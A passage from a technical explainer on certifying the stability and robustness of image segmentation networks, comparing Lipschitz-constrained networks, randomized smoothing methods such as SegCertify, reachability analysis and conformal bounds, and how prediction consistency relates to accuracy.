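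The solution is to fix each layer's constant at 1 in advance. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The first adds a penalty to the training loss when a layer's weights stretch vectors too much, which gets L close to 1 but doesn't guarantee it. The second calculates the weights from freely adjustable numbers, using a formula that always gives the layer a constant of at most 1. The third changes the training algorithm so each step moves from one permitted set of weights to another. Massena and colleagues use the second, which adds no computation after training because the final weights can be stored.

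The Lipschitz network is based on DeepLabV3, a convolutional segmentation network that processes features at several scales in parallel and then combines them. If N branches each have a Lipschitz constant of 1, their sum can have a constant of N, and concatenating their outputs can give a constant of √N. The Lipschitz network therefore divides sums by N and concatenated outputs by √N. It also replaces batch normalisation, which can amplify changes by rescaling features, with a version that only centres the features.

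These constraints cost accuracy. The table compares two networks with the same layout on Cityscapes, both trained to be as accurate as possible.

| Network | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unconstrained | 94.41% | 64.55% |
| Lipschitz | 92.07% | 51.80% |

The drop is just over 2 points in pixel accuracy but almost 13 in mean IoU, so it probably comes mainly from small or rare classes. Training is also slower. On pet photographs, the Lipschitz network took 2.36 times as long per step as the unconstrained one with batches of 30 images, but only 1.09 times with batches of 100.

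The Lipschitz network in the table is also of little use for certification because, according to Massena and colleagues, its decisions are too brittle to give meaningful guarantees. For their certification results, they had to accept lower accuracy to get networks with larger margins.

### Trading accuracy for stability

The setting that controls this trade is the temperature, which rescales the logits inside the training loss. In the form that Brau and colleagues give, the loss divides the logits by a temperature t before computing cross-entropy. With two classes, a correctly classified pixel with margin M then pulls on the weights with a strength of

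1 / (1 + e^(M/t))

With margin M = 0.5 and temperature t = 1, the strength is 0.38, so training still pushes to widen the margin. With t = 0.05, the strength is about 0.00005, so the pixel has almost no effect on training. Training then mostly corrects pixels that are still wrong, which raises accuracy but leaves many margins small. An ordinary network can offset the temperature by rescaling its logits, but a Lipschitz network can't scale them up beyond its limit, so the temperature has a lasting effect.

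(Massena and colleagues use the word the other way round. A high temperature in their paper gives an accurate network. They set it to 20 for Cityscapes and 5 for the pet and polyp images.)

A plot for a small network trained on photographs of cats and dogs shows that changing the temperature trades stability@50 against mean IoU. Only mean IoU requires labels. A developer who reported stability alone could make the network look better by choosing the temperature that maximises stability, because the report would not show the resulting loss of accuracy.

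### Results on street scenes

The paper shows stability only in its figures. These include the cats-and-dogs plot, a polyp example, and a street scene that shows which groups of adjacent predictions keep all but a fixed number of their pixels at ε = 0.1. The certification results in the tables all use labels.

The main table compares the certified pixel accuracy of the Lipschitz network and SegCertify on 1024 × 1024 Cityscapes images. SegCertify, a method from 2021, takes a vote over noisy copies of the image and may abstain on a pixel. Massena and colleagues count abstentions as errors.

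| ε (ℓ2) | Method | Runs of the network | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | Lipschitz | 1 | 81.80% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.48% | 59.8 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.13% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 77.34% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.91% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.84% | 63.3 s |

Because certified accuracy can't exceed certified stability, the Lipschitz network's certified stability on the same images must average at least 81.80% at ε = 0.1 and 77.34% at ε = 0.17.

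With enough noisy copies, SegCertify does slightly better at the smaller budget and clearly better at the larger one, but it takes about 600 times as long. Massena and colleagues left out a later sampling method, LocalizedLP, because its published running time is 1,204 seconds per image.

The factor of 600 may overstate the underlying difference. Going from 60 runs to 120 added only 3 seconds, so most of the minute is apparently spent on a statistical test for each pixel rather than on running the network. A faster implementation of that test could greatly reduce the difference. Even if the tests took no time, 80 runs would take several seconds, which is still too slow for video.

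Three other differences affect the comparison. SegCertify ran on an unconstrained network, which is more accurate to begin with. Its results cover 100 images, while the Lipschitz figures cover the whole test set. SegCertify also identifies which pixels can't change, with a probability of error (here 0.1%), while the Lipschitz certificate gives only their number, but with certainty.

To compare the certificates alone, Massena and colleagues also ran both methods on the same Lipschitz network, using 128 × 128 pixel pet photographs and ε = 0.1. SegCertify needed more than 1,000 noisy copies to give the better certificate, which made it about 2,000 times slower. On Cityscapes it needed only 80, so its good results there are probably due mostly to the unconstrained network. The pet experiment also confirms that the Lipschitz bound isn't tight, because sampling with enough copies gives a better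 certificate for the same network.

### Small classes and polyps

For the "person" class on Cityscapes, the certificate is much weaker. The table gives the lowest IoU that the proof can't rule out.

| ε (ℓ2) | Worst-case IoU, "person" |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 47.37% |
| 0.01 | 31.76% |
| 0.025 | 21.15% |
| 0.05 | 11.43% |
| 0.075 | 6.49% |
| 0.1 | 3.83% |

At the budget where certified accuracy for the whole image is 81.80%, the guaranteed IoU for people is only 3.83%. Massena and colleagues attribute this to how few pixels the class covers. The bound is pessimistic, so an attack may not be able to bring the IoU that low, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

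The figures could be slightly worse than they look, because the formulas for IoU omit the division by √2 that the main text uses in the budget needed to change a pixel. This may be a slip in the notation, but if the calculation also omitted it, the last row would hold for a budget of about 0.07 instead of 0.1.

(The stated running time is also odd. It is 38 seconds for the whole test set, or 8 milliseconds per image, which would mean about 4,750 images. All of Cityscapes has 5,000 finely labelled images.)

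For polyps, they certify the false negative rate, the share of true polyp pixels that the network misses. The proof guarantees an average rate of at most 61.2% at ε = 0.1, 76.8% at 0.2 and 87.1% at 0.3. Conversely, the average budget needed to make the network miss 70% of polyp pixels is at least 0.423, rising to at least 0.563 for 85% and at least 0.675 for 95%.

These two sets of numbers can both be right, even though the guaranteed rate is already above 70% at ε = 0.2, because they average different things. The first averages the missed share over images at a fixed budget, and the second averages the budget over images. A few very robust images can raise the average budget a lot, but no image can lower the missed share below zero, so the average budget of 0.423 is probably well above what a typical image would need.

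One of the paper's illustrations shows such a robust image. The network, which is smaller here, misses 1% of the polyp on the clean frame, and the proof guarantees that it misses no more than 14% at ε = 0.25. The average guarantee at a similar budget is around 80%.

### The gap between the proof and real attacks

Massena and colleagues ran three published attacks (ALMA, ASMA and PDPGD) on each of 500 pet photographs and kept the result with the lowest pixel accuracy for each image. Accuracy under attack stayed high, even as the gap between it and the certificate grew with ε.

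They consider the bound tight at small budgets. At larger budgets, a useful certificate would need a network with larger margins and lower accuracy. Three attacks may also be too few to find the worst perturbation, because Halmosi and colleagues ran ten and found that the strongest attack varied between networks. The experiment used labels, but a tester could repeat it for stability by giving the attacks the clean mask instead.

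### How large the certified radii are

Spread evenly over a 1024 × 1024 colour image, an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 changes each value by only about one seventieth of a grey level (1/255 of the full range). An attacker who had to store the result as an ordinary 8-bit image could change at most 650 of the 3.1 million values, each by one level. The ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 used in many attack studies allows an ℓ2 change of about 56, more than 500 times as much.

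For comparison, when a camera rounds each colour value to the nearest grey level, it introduces a root-mean-square error of about 0.29 levels. Over the whole image, this comes to an ℓ2 distance of about 2.0, twenty times the budget in the certificate.

The same ε means more on a smaller image, because it is spread over fewer values:

| Images | Size in pixels | ε = 0.1 spread evenly, in grey levels | ℓ2 size of an 8/255 change |
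| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 1024 × 1024 | 0.014 | 56 |
| Polyps (Kvasir-SEG) | 256 × 256 | 0.058 | 14 |
| Pets (Oxford-IIIT Pet) | 128 × 128 | 0.115 | 7 |

Even on the pet images, ε = 0.1 is about 70 times smaller than the 8/255 change, so the certificates do not cover most of the range that attackers use. Attacks at 8/255 have reduced the scores of many networks to almost zero, and a Lipschitz certificate of this size guarantees nothing about the result at that strength.

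The certificate also covers attacks that concentrate the budget in a few colour values. It would not cover a sticker on a road sign or a change in the lighting, because these alter many colour values by many levels.

### Where Lipschitz networks stand

Most work on Lipschitz networks is still about classifying images. In their review, Brau and colleagues cite one work on segmentation, by Massena and colleagues. Some of the same researchers have also worked on object detection, where a network draws boxes around objects. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) build a detector under the same kind of constraint.

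Many recent vision models, including the SAM family, are hard to certify this way because they use attention layers, which weight each part of the input according to the other parts. A standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant, because the input affects both the weights and the values they multiply. Several replacements have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network built from attention layers) with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. Massena and colleagues chose a convolutional network for this reason. Applying their method to SAM 3 would currently require replacing its main components.

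Larger networks and more data help somewhat. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes a recent design, LipNeXt, that extends the approach to billions of parameters by replacing convolutions with shifts of the image features. Adding synthetic training images has raised certified accuracy by up to 8 points in some classification experiments. On the CIFAR-10 dataset of small photographs, doubling the training set adds about 5 points. At that rate, large gains would need enormous amounts of data, and for segmentation each new image would also need a training mask.

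The software may also fail to compute what the proof requires, because the theorem assumes exact arithmetic and computers round. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of the code for GloRo, an earlier certified classifier, found flaws that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the code certified a network as robust on 98.42% of test images of handwritten digits, but attacks within the certified distance succeeded more often than such a certificate allows.

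One source of error is the power method, a common way to estimate how much a layer can stretch a vector. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and a radius that is too large. If the true constant of each of 50 layers were 1% above its estimate, the true L could be 1.64 times the assumed one, making the certified radii too large by the same factor. Methods that approach the value from above avoid this error.

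Segmentation may be more sensitive to rounding than classification. In the street-scene calculation above, the certificate adds up about 210,000 squared terms, each around 0.00000005, and compares the total with 0.01. These terms come from margins of about 0.0003, which are differences between much larger logits, so small errors in the logits could affect the result. A careful implementation would subtract a bound on the rounding error from each margin before sorting the pixels.

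## Certifying stability by sampling and by reachability analysis

Lipschitz certificates need a network built and trained for the purpose. Randomized smoothing works with any segmentation network, including those with attention layers, because it only counts the network's predictions on noisy copies of the image. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) extended the idea from image classification to segmentation. Massena and colleagues compared its algorithm, SegCertify, with their own certificates.

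### Voting over noisy copies

SegCertify has two main settings. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to every colour value, and the threshold τ, between 0.5 and 1, is the share of votes that a class has to exceed. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Run the network on a few noisy copies of the image (10 in the experiments) and note the most frequent class at each pixel as its candidate.
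2. Run it on a larger set of fresh noisy copies, such as 100, and count how often each pixel gets its candidate class.
3. For each pixel, test whether the count is high enough to show that the candidate's true probability is above τ.
4. Make the tests stricter to allow for the number of pixels.
5. Keep the candidate class where the pixel passes and abstain everywhere else.

Step 2 needs fresh copies because a class that won the first vote by luck would also look good in a test on the same copies. None of the steps uses labels.

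The certificate covers every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. About 75% of standard normal values are below 0.674, so Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.674. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.25 × 0.674, or about 0.17.

This formula comes from a theorem that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved for image classifiers in 2019. Adding δ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If a class has probability p on the clean image, its probability on the perturbed image is at least

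Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

The worst case is a flat boundary between the classes, perpendicular to δ. If p is above τ and ‖δ‖ is below R, the expression is above one half, so the class still has the majority.

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. With σ = 0.25, each colour value typically moves by 64 on the 0–255 scale. On a 1024 × 2048 Cityscapes image, the noise has an ℓ2 norm of about 627, roughly 3,700 times the certified radius. Ordinary networks do badly on images this noisy, so Fischer and colleagues trained theirs with noise, which lowered its pixel accuracy from 97% to 91% and its mean IoU from 81% to 57%.

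### How many votes a pixel needs

Fischer and colleagues limit the chance of even one false certificate in a whole image to 0.1%. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, so if each test had a 0.1% chance of wrongly certifying a pixel, the image could contain around 2,000 false certificates.

The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the 0.1% by the number of pixels. With τ = 0.75 and 100 noisy copies, a pixel tested alone would need 89 votes for its candidate class, compared with 98 after correcting for 2.1 million pixels.

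The Holm correction is slightly less strict. It starts with the pixels that have the strongest evidence and divides the 0.1% by the number of pixels still to be tested. Once about 77% of the pixels have passed with 98 votes or more, 97 votes are enough for the next pixels. The difference is small in practice. When Fischer and colleagues switched from Holm to Bonferroni on Cityscapes, the abstention rate rose by at most 0.3 percentage points at a single image scale, and by 1.7 points when the network combined several scales.

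A higher threshold also requires more copies. With τ = 0.95, even 100 votes out of 100 would not be enough to certify a class, because a class with a probability of exactly 0.95 would win every vote 0.6% of the time. Certification at this threshold needs at least 419 copies, and the experiments used 500. With 300 copies, the highest usable τ is about 0.93 by the same calculation. In the experiment with 300 copies, certified accuracy fell gradually up to τ = 0.92 and then dropped suddenly.

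Fischer and colleagues also describe a version that tolerates a few false certificates. In a simulation with a million pixels, allowing one false certificate greatly increased the number of pixels certified. This version suits stability because a tester who allows b false certificates among N pixels can subtract b/N from the certified share. For a two-megapixel image, allowing 1,000 false certificates would lower that share by only 0.05 percentage points.

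### What SegCertify certifies

The certificate applies to the smoothed model's majority-vote mask. A hospital that relied on the certificate would therefore have to use that mask, which requires running the network on many noisy copies of every frame.

The guarantee also has a gap for abstentions, because Fischer and colleagues state their theorem for the abstaining model but prove it only for the majority vote. Suppose a pixel's class has a probability of 0.76 on the clean image, with σ = 0.25 and a threshold of τ = 0.75. A perturbation of size 0.16 could reduce this probability to 0.53. The class would still win the majority vote, but the abstaining model would give no class on the perturbed image because 0.53 is below the threshold.

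For the majority-vote mask, the share of pixels on which SegCertify does not abstain is a lower bound on worst-case stability. Subtracting a published abstention rate from 100% therefore gives a stability certificate. In *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) ran SegCertify on 200 images from each of several datasets. The table shows the stability bounds derived from their abstention rates for Cityscapes and for ACDC, a set of street scenes in fog, night, rain and snow. Only the accuracy columns require labels.

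| σ | τ | Radius | Cityscapes: certified stability | Cityscapes: certified accuracy | ACDC: certified stability | ACDC: certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 93% | 89% | 79% | 67% |
| 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 86% | 81% | 73% | 57% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 74% | 41% | 74% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 88% | 86% | 71% | 63% |
| 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 78% | 76% | 61% | 51% |
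| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 61% | 36% | 61% | 22% |

When σ increases from 0.33 to 0.50 on ACDC, with τ = 0.75, certified stability rises by one percentage point while certified accuracy falls from 57% to 25%. About half of the pixels are then certified but wrong, though this figure is approximate if the abstention rates include pixels without labels. The network was trained with noise at σ = 0.25, and at twice that level it apparently makes the same mistakes on many noisy copies of an image. A tester without labels would see no sign of these mistakes and could report a larger radius.

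For this network, raising τ is a better way to enlarge the radius than raising σ. Both the radius and the certified accuracy are higher with σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.95 than with σ = 0.50 and τ = 0.75, though the higher τ takes 500 noisy copies instead of 100.

### How to count abstentions

When a tester runs the abstaining model before and after an attack, the stability score depends on how the tester counts abstentions. Suppose the model gives a class to 80 of the 100 pixels in a clean image and abstains on the other 20. On the perturbed image, 70 of the 80 keep their class and 10 become abstentions. Of the 20 pixels the model first abstained on, 15 remain abstentions and 5 get a class.

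| Treatment of abstentions | Calculation | Stability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as unstable | 70/100 | 70% |
| Treat abstention as one more class | (70 + 15)/100 | 85% |
| Ignore pixels with an abstention in either image | 70/70 | 100% |

If abstention counts as a class, a model that abstains everywhere has perfect stability. Ignoring abstentions is no better, and it makes a certified score meaningless, because every remaining pixel is certified and the score is always 100%. Counting abstentions as unstable gives the safest single number, but it treats a withheld answer like a changed one, and the two may call for different responses. A driving system can slow down when part of the mask is blank, but it has no warning when the predicted class changes from road to pavement. Reporting the abstention rate separately preserves this distinction. In the example, 70% of pixels kept their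 class, 30% had an abstention in at least one image, and none switched from one class to another.

Fischer and colleagues count abstentions as errors in pixel accuracy. For mean IoU, they leave abstained pixels out of the predicted regions, which can raise the score by removing false positives. At full image scale with σ = 0.25, the certified mean IoU on Cityscapes was 59%, compared with 57% for the base network without a certificate.

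That IoU can be higher than the worst case under attack. Suppose a pedestrian covers 100 pixels, and SegCertify certifies 60 of them as pedestrian but abstains on the other 40 and on 30 nearby background pixels. If abstentions don't count as pedestrian predictions, the IoU is 60/100. But the certificate doesn't cover the 30 background pixels, so an attacker may be able to turn them into pedestrian, and the guaranteed IoU is only 60/130, or 46%.

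### Coarser classes instead of abstentions

Many abstentions occur at pixels whose votes are split between similar classes. If half of the votes at a pixel are for "car" and half are for "truck", neither class passes the threshold, even though every vote is for a vehicle. Anani and colleagues certify such a pixel as "vehicle".

The AdaptiveCertify algorithm uses the first few noisy copies to find uncertain pixels. It averages the network's class probabilities over these copies and computes the gap between the top two classes. The smaller the gap, the coarser the group of classes it assigns to the pixel. It then takes fresh copies, converts each vote to the pixel's assigned level, and runs the same tests as SegCertify. Its abstention rate therefore can't exceed SegCertify's.

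Coarser classes also make it easy to inflate a score. If every class belonged to one group called "everything", all pixels would be certified and the result would be useless. To account for this, Anani and colleagues introduced certified information gain (CIG). A pixel that the algorithm certifies correctly earns

1 − log G / log K

where K is the number of fine classes in the dataset and G is the number that the certified label covers. Wrong and abstained pixels earn nothing, and CIG is the average over all pixels. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, "person" earns 1, a group of two classes earns 0.76, a group of six earns 0.39, and "everything" earns 0. If all labels are fine, CIG is the same as certified accuracy.

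At a radius of 0.34 on Cityscapes, AdaptiveCertify reduced abstentions from 26% to 15%, but CIG rose only from 0.41 to 0.44. On COCO-Stuff, which has 171 classes, abstentions fell from 45% to 32% and CIG rose from 0.31 to 0.35. CIG rose less than abstentions fell, partly because coarse labels score lower and probably also because some of the newly certified pixels are wrong.

CIG needs ground truth, and so does the choice of when to use coarser groups, since Anani and colleagues picked the cut-offs that gave the highest CIG. A label-free version could give a certified pixel the same credit whether its prediction is right or wrong. For example, if 80% of pixels have a certified fine class, 10% have a certified group of two classes and 10% are abstentions, the score on Cityscapes would be 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.76, or about 0.88. Like stability, this score would measure only whether the prediction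 holds, but it would give less credit for coarser groups.

Abstentions are most common at the edges of objects. On Cityscapes, SegCertify abstained on 19.3% of boundary pixels and 5.1% of the others. Coarser classes reduced these figures to 13.7% and 3.7%. Small objects have more edge for their size, so a whole-image certificate probably covers a smaller share of a distant pedestrian than of the road.

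### Certifying many pixels together

SegCertify certifies each pixel separately. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022), like the Lipschitz certificate, accounts for all pixels sharing one attack budget. For each output, it adds less noise to the parts of the image that matter most to that output and more noise elsewhere. Its certificates therefore reflect how little a change in a distant part of the image can affect a given pixel's label.

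A simple case has an image with a left and a right half. For pixels in the left half, the noise has σ = 0.25 on the left and σ = 1 on the right, and for pixels in the right half it is the other way round. Every pixel's class has a probability of 0.75. If the attacker's perturbation has a squared norm of a on the left and b on the right, changing the pixels in each half requires

left: a/0.25² + b/1² ≥ 0.674²

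right: a/1² + b/0.25² ≥ 0.674²

Changing one half takes a total budget of at least 0.17, the same as with SegCertify. Changing both halves takes at least 0.23. For budgets between 0.17 and 0.23, certified stability is 50%, whereas certifying each pixel on its own would give 0%.

The method needs separate noisy copies for each noise pattern, so dividing an image into a 4 × 6 grid with one pattern per cell would take 24 times as many runs as SegCertify for the same number of votes per pixel. The example also assumes that the class keeps its probability of 0.75 despite the heavy noise in the other half. This is plausible for a network that relies on nearby pixels, but Fischer and colleagues point out that modern segmentation networks commonly use information from the whole image.

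### Removing the noise first

Smoothing loses accuracy because the network has to segment very noisy images. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) first removes the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. The certificate remains valid because the theorem holds for any function from images to classes, including the denoiser and segmentation network combined. This improved certified accuracy and mean IoU on Cityscapes and Pascal Context with off-the-shelf models, so the segmentation network needed no special training. However, the method has to run the diffusion model, which is large, on every noisy copy.

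Even crude denoising can help. Fischer and colleagues found that shrinking the image before segmentation averages away some of the noise. On Cityscapes with σ = 0.50, halving the image's width and height raised certified accuracy from 34% to 86%.

### Bounding every logit

Reachability analysis gives a certificate for the unsmoothed network. It takes a set of perturbed images and computes lower and upper bounds on each logit over the whole set. Comparing these bounds gives each pixel one of three labels. The table shows three pixels that the network classifies as road on the clean image.

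| Road logit | Pavement logit | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.2 to 4.6 | 1.0 to 2.9 | Robust |
| 3.0 to 4.6 | 2.5 to 4.1 | Unknown |
| 0.5 to 1.8 | 2.2 to 3.9 | Non-robust |

A pixel is robust if the lowest possible logit of its clean class is above the highest possible logit of every other class. It is non-robust if some other class always has a higher logit than the clean class. Otherwise, it is unknown. If the bounds hold for every image in the set, a pixel can be non-robust only when the set excludes the clean image, as in "every version of this image in which these pixels are darker".

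An unknown pixel may be stable. In the second row, the two logits might rise and fall together, with the road logit always 0.5 higher. The class would then never change, but the separate ranges overlap because they don't show how the logits vary together.

*Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of verification for segmentation networks, building on earlier work with classifiers. Two members of that team, Diego Manzanas Lopez and Taylor Johnson, also worked on *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), which uses the Robustness Value, the percentage of robust pixels. The Robustness Value is a lower bound on worst-case stability if the logit bounds are certain to hold.

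Exact guarantees have been hard to get for large networks. In the 2025 experiments, two established verification tools, α,β-CROWN and NNV, ran out of memory on a machine with 512 GB of RAM when applied to networks with 5 to 15 million parameters. For a street scene of 720 × 960 pixels with 12 classes, a tool has to bound 8.3 million logits.

### Bounds from random samples

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* instead estimates the bounds from samples, using conformal inference, a statistical method that predicts the range of new observations from earlier ones. In the simplest version of the method, the tester draws random perturbations from a chosen distribution and runs the network on each. The tester uses one group of samples to compute a centre and a typical spread for every logit. For each sample in a separate calibration group, the tester then finds the logit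 furthest from its centre, measured in units of that logit's spread, and records the distance as the sample's score.

Most experiments used 8,000 calibration samples. The tester sorts their scores, takes the second-highest, and widens every logit's range to that many spreads. A new random perturbation can push a logit outside its range only if the perturbation's score is higher than this one.

The guarantee has two percentages. Coverage is the share of random perturbations that keep every logit within its range. Confidence is the probability that the calibration samples gave a range with at least that coverage. Suppose that the true coverage were only 99.9%, so that each sample had a 0.1% chance of exceeding the limit. The chance that at most one of 8,000 samples did so would be

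0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰ + 8,000 × 0.001 × 0.999⁷⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.003

The tester can therefore be 99.7% confident that coverage is at least 99.9%. Unlike SegCertify, this method needs no correction for the number of pixels, because each score is already based on the worst logit in the image.

A single box around millions of logits tends to be too wide. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, trained a simpler surrogate network to reduce this problem, but that method could not handle perturbations of as many pixels. The newer method compresses the sampled outputs to a few main directions and moves each new output to the nearest mixture of the sampled ones. Conformal inference then only has to bound the error this introduces.

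The main experiments averaged the Robustness Value over 200 test images per dataset:

| Dataset | Network | Whole-image perturbation | Average time per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays (Lung Segmentation) | UNet, 14.8 million parameters | ℓ2 ball | 5.6 minutes |
| Retinal scans (OCTA-500) | UNet, 5.5 million parameters | ℓ∞ ball | 9.8 minutes |
| Street scenes (CamVid) | BiSeNet, 12.5 million parameters | ℓ2 ball | 18.3 minutes |

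In another test on each dataset, the researchers darkened a random selection of bright pixels. The paper plots how the Robustness Value varies with the size of the perturbation and the number of darkened pixels. To check the bounds, the researchers drew a million further perturbations of one CamVid image. Only about 3 fell outside the bounds, although the guarantee allowed 1,000. The samples covered a range 53% as wide as the bounds, so some pixels may be unknown only because the bounds are loose.

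### Random perturbations and attacks

The conformal guarantee covers perturbations drawn from the chosen distribution, not every perturbation in the set. If the Robustness Value is 95%, at least 99.9% of random perturbations leave stability at 95% or higher, but an attacker can search for one of the others. SegCertify also has a small chance of error, but only because its votes may be misleading. If they are not, its certificate holds against every perturbation within the radius.

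This difference probably explains most of the gap in a comparison on Cityscapes. The comparison used the simple conformal method with uniform draws from an ℓ2 ball and 99% coverage. The table gives the share of pixels that each method failed to certify.

| Radius | SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify | Conformal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.064% |
| 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 0.071% |
| 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.076% |

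(The paper credits the SegCertify figures to an unrelated work on linear systems, but they match those that Anani and colleagues report.)

The conformal figure hardly changes when the radius grows almost fivefold, because the images have so many dimensions. A Cityscapes image has about 6.3 million colour values, and a random perturbation spreads its size over all of them in no particular direction. At a radius of 0.82, it changes a typical colour value by less than a tenth of a step.

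Whether a pixel changes label depends on how far the perturbation moves in the one direction that lowers its margin. For a random perturbation of size r, this distance is typically r/√6,300,000, or about r/2,500, and only one in a thousand moves further than about r/810. An attacker can move the full distance r in that direction. If the network is close to linear around the image, a pixel that keeps its label under 99.9% of random perturbations of size 0.82 may change under an attack of size 0.001.

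*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* acknowledges that the guarantees differ, and leaves an extension to distributions other than the one sampled for future work. The current guarantee suits disturbances that no attacker chooses, such as sensor noise, provided that the tester samples from a realistic model of them. Sampling uniformly from a ball is rarely realistic, because real camera noise depends on brightness, temperature and exposure.

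## Whether consistent predictions are accurate in practice

Stability alone proves nothing about accuracy, as the constant predictor shows. Trained networks are rarely that extreme, though, and their more consistent predictions might usually be the more accurate ones. "Consistent" here means that predictions which ought to match do match, for example on an image and a rotated copy of it, or from two networks trained for the same job. Stability is one kind of consistency. Researchers have compared consistency with accuracy in three ways:

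- across models, to choose the best one
- across datasets, to estimate how accurate one model is on new images
- across one model's predictions, to find the ones that somebody should check

Consistency and accuracy may be correlated in one comparison, such as between networks, but not in another, such as between one network's masks. Suppose all of network A's masks are 95% consistent and 60% to 100% accurate, while all of network B's are 80% consistent and 40% to 70% accurate. Ranking the networks by consistency correctly puts A first, but we can't use consistency to find A's bad masks because it is the same for all of them.

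### Ranking image classifiers

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, tested 150 image classifiers that developers had trained or fine-tuned on the ImageNet photographs. They rotated each test image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and gave each pair of predictions a score called effective invariance (EI):

EI = √(p · p′) if the two predicted classes match, and 0 if they don't

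Here p and p′ are the network's confidence in its prediction for the original and the rotated image. The score can be computed without labels, and a matching pair with confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6.

Across the models, the correlation r between average EI and accuracy was above 0.915, both on ordinary test images and on several sets that differed from the training data. (An r of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none. It was calculated after stretching the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%.) When EI was measured by removing the image's colour instead of rotating it, r was 0.900 on the ordinary images and 0.940 on paintings and other artistic renditions. On two very hard test sets, r was about 0.88 or higher, but the rank correlation fell as low as 0.70.

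Stability corresponds to a simpler score that Deng and colleagues also tested, which gives every matching pair 1 regardless of confidence. This score clearly correlated with accuracy on ordinary images, but its correlation on shifted images was weaker than EI's. Other measures did much worse. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of class probabilities had a correlation of −0.86 with accuracy on ordinary images (negative because a low divergence means high consistency). On three shifted sets, the correlation was −0.17, +0.13 and −0.30. The probabilities on hard images are often spread over many classes, so the divergence can be low even when the two predictions have different top classes.

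The relationship also depends on the models' training. Fourteen versions of one network, five of them trained to resist attacks, followed the general trend on two test sets but departed from it on a third, which contains photographs chosen because a similar network got them wrong. Deng and colleagues warn that networks designed to be invariant to rotation may also behave differently. Lipschitz networks raise the same concern for stability because their design limits how much the output can change, whether or not it is correct.

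Deng and colleagues found similar results when they compared a single model's performance across datasets. They tested six classifiers on sets of artificially corrupted images, and the correlation (r) between effective invariance (EI) and accuracy was above 0.90 for each classifier. They didn't test segmentation, and they note that training on pixel labels may give a different pattern.

### Disagreement between two trained networks

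A correlation can rank datasets by difficulty, but getting an accuracy figure from it requires fitting a line to labelled data. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, get a figure without this step. They train the same network twice, with different random choices, and count the share of unlabelled images on which the two networks disagree. If both have an error rate of e, this share could be anywhere from 0 to 2e, but in their experiments it was close to e.

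The table shows averages over 100 networks trained on 10,000 of the small photographs in CIFAR-10.

| What differed between the networks | Test error | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. Suppose we train many networks and collect the images on which 80% of them predict "cat" and 20% predict "dog". The group of networks is calibrated if 80% of those images are cats and 20% are dogs. Two networks picked at random disagree on an image with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. One network picked at random is wrong on 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, so its error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. The same holds for every other split of the votes,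 so on average the disagreement equals the error. Without perfect calibration, disagreement and error differ by at most the calibration error, as Jiang and colleagues define it.

Calibration rules out a constant predictor. If every network labels every pixel as road, the vote for road is unanimous, so the networks are calibrated only if every pixel is road.

The theorem holds for any source of randomness, so we could also apply it to one segmentation network run on many noisy copies of an image, but calibration would probably fail there. Slight noise leaves nearly every pixel with the same class in every copy, so a calibrated network would have to be right on nearly every pixel. If a network is 90% accurate and two noisy copies give different classes on 1% of pixels, disagreement underestimates the error by nine percentage points. Two separately trained networks can more easily make different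 mistakes.

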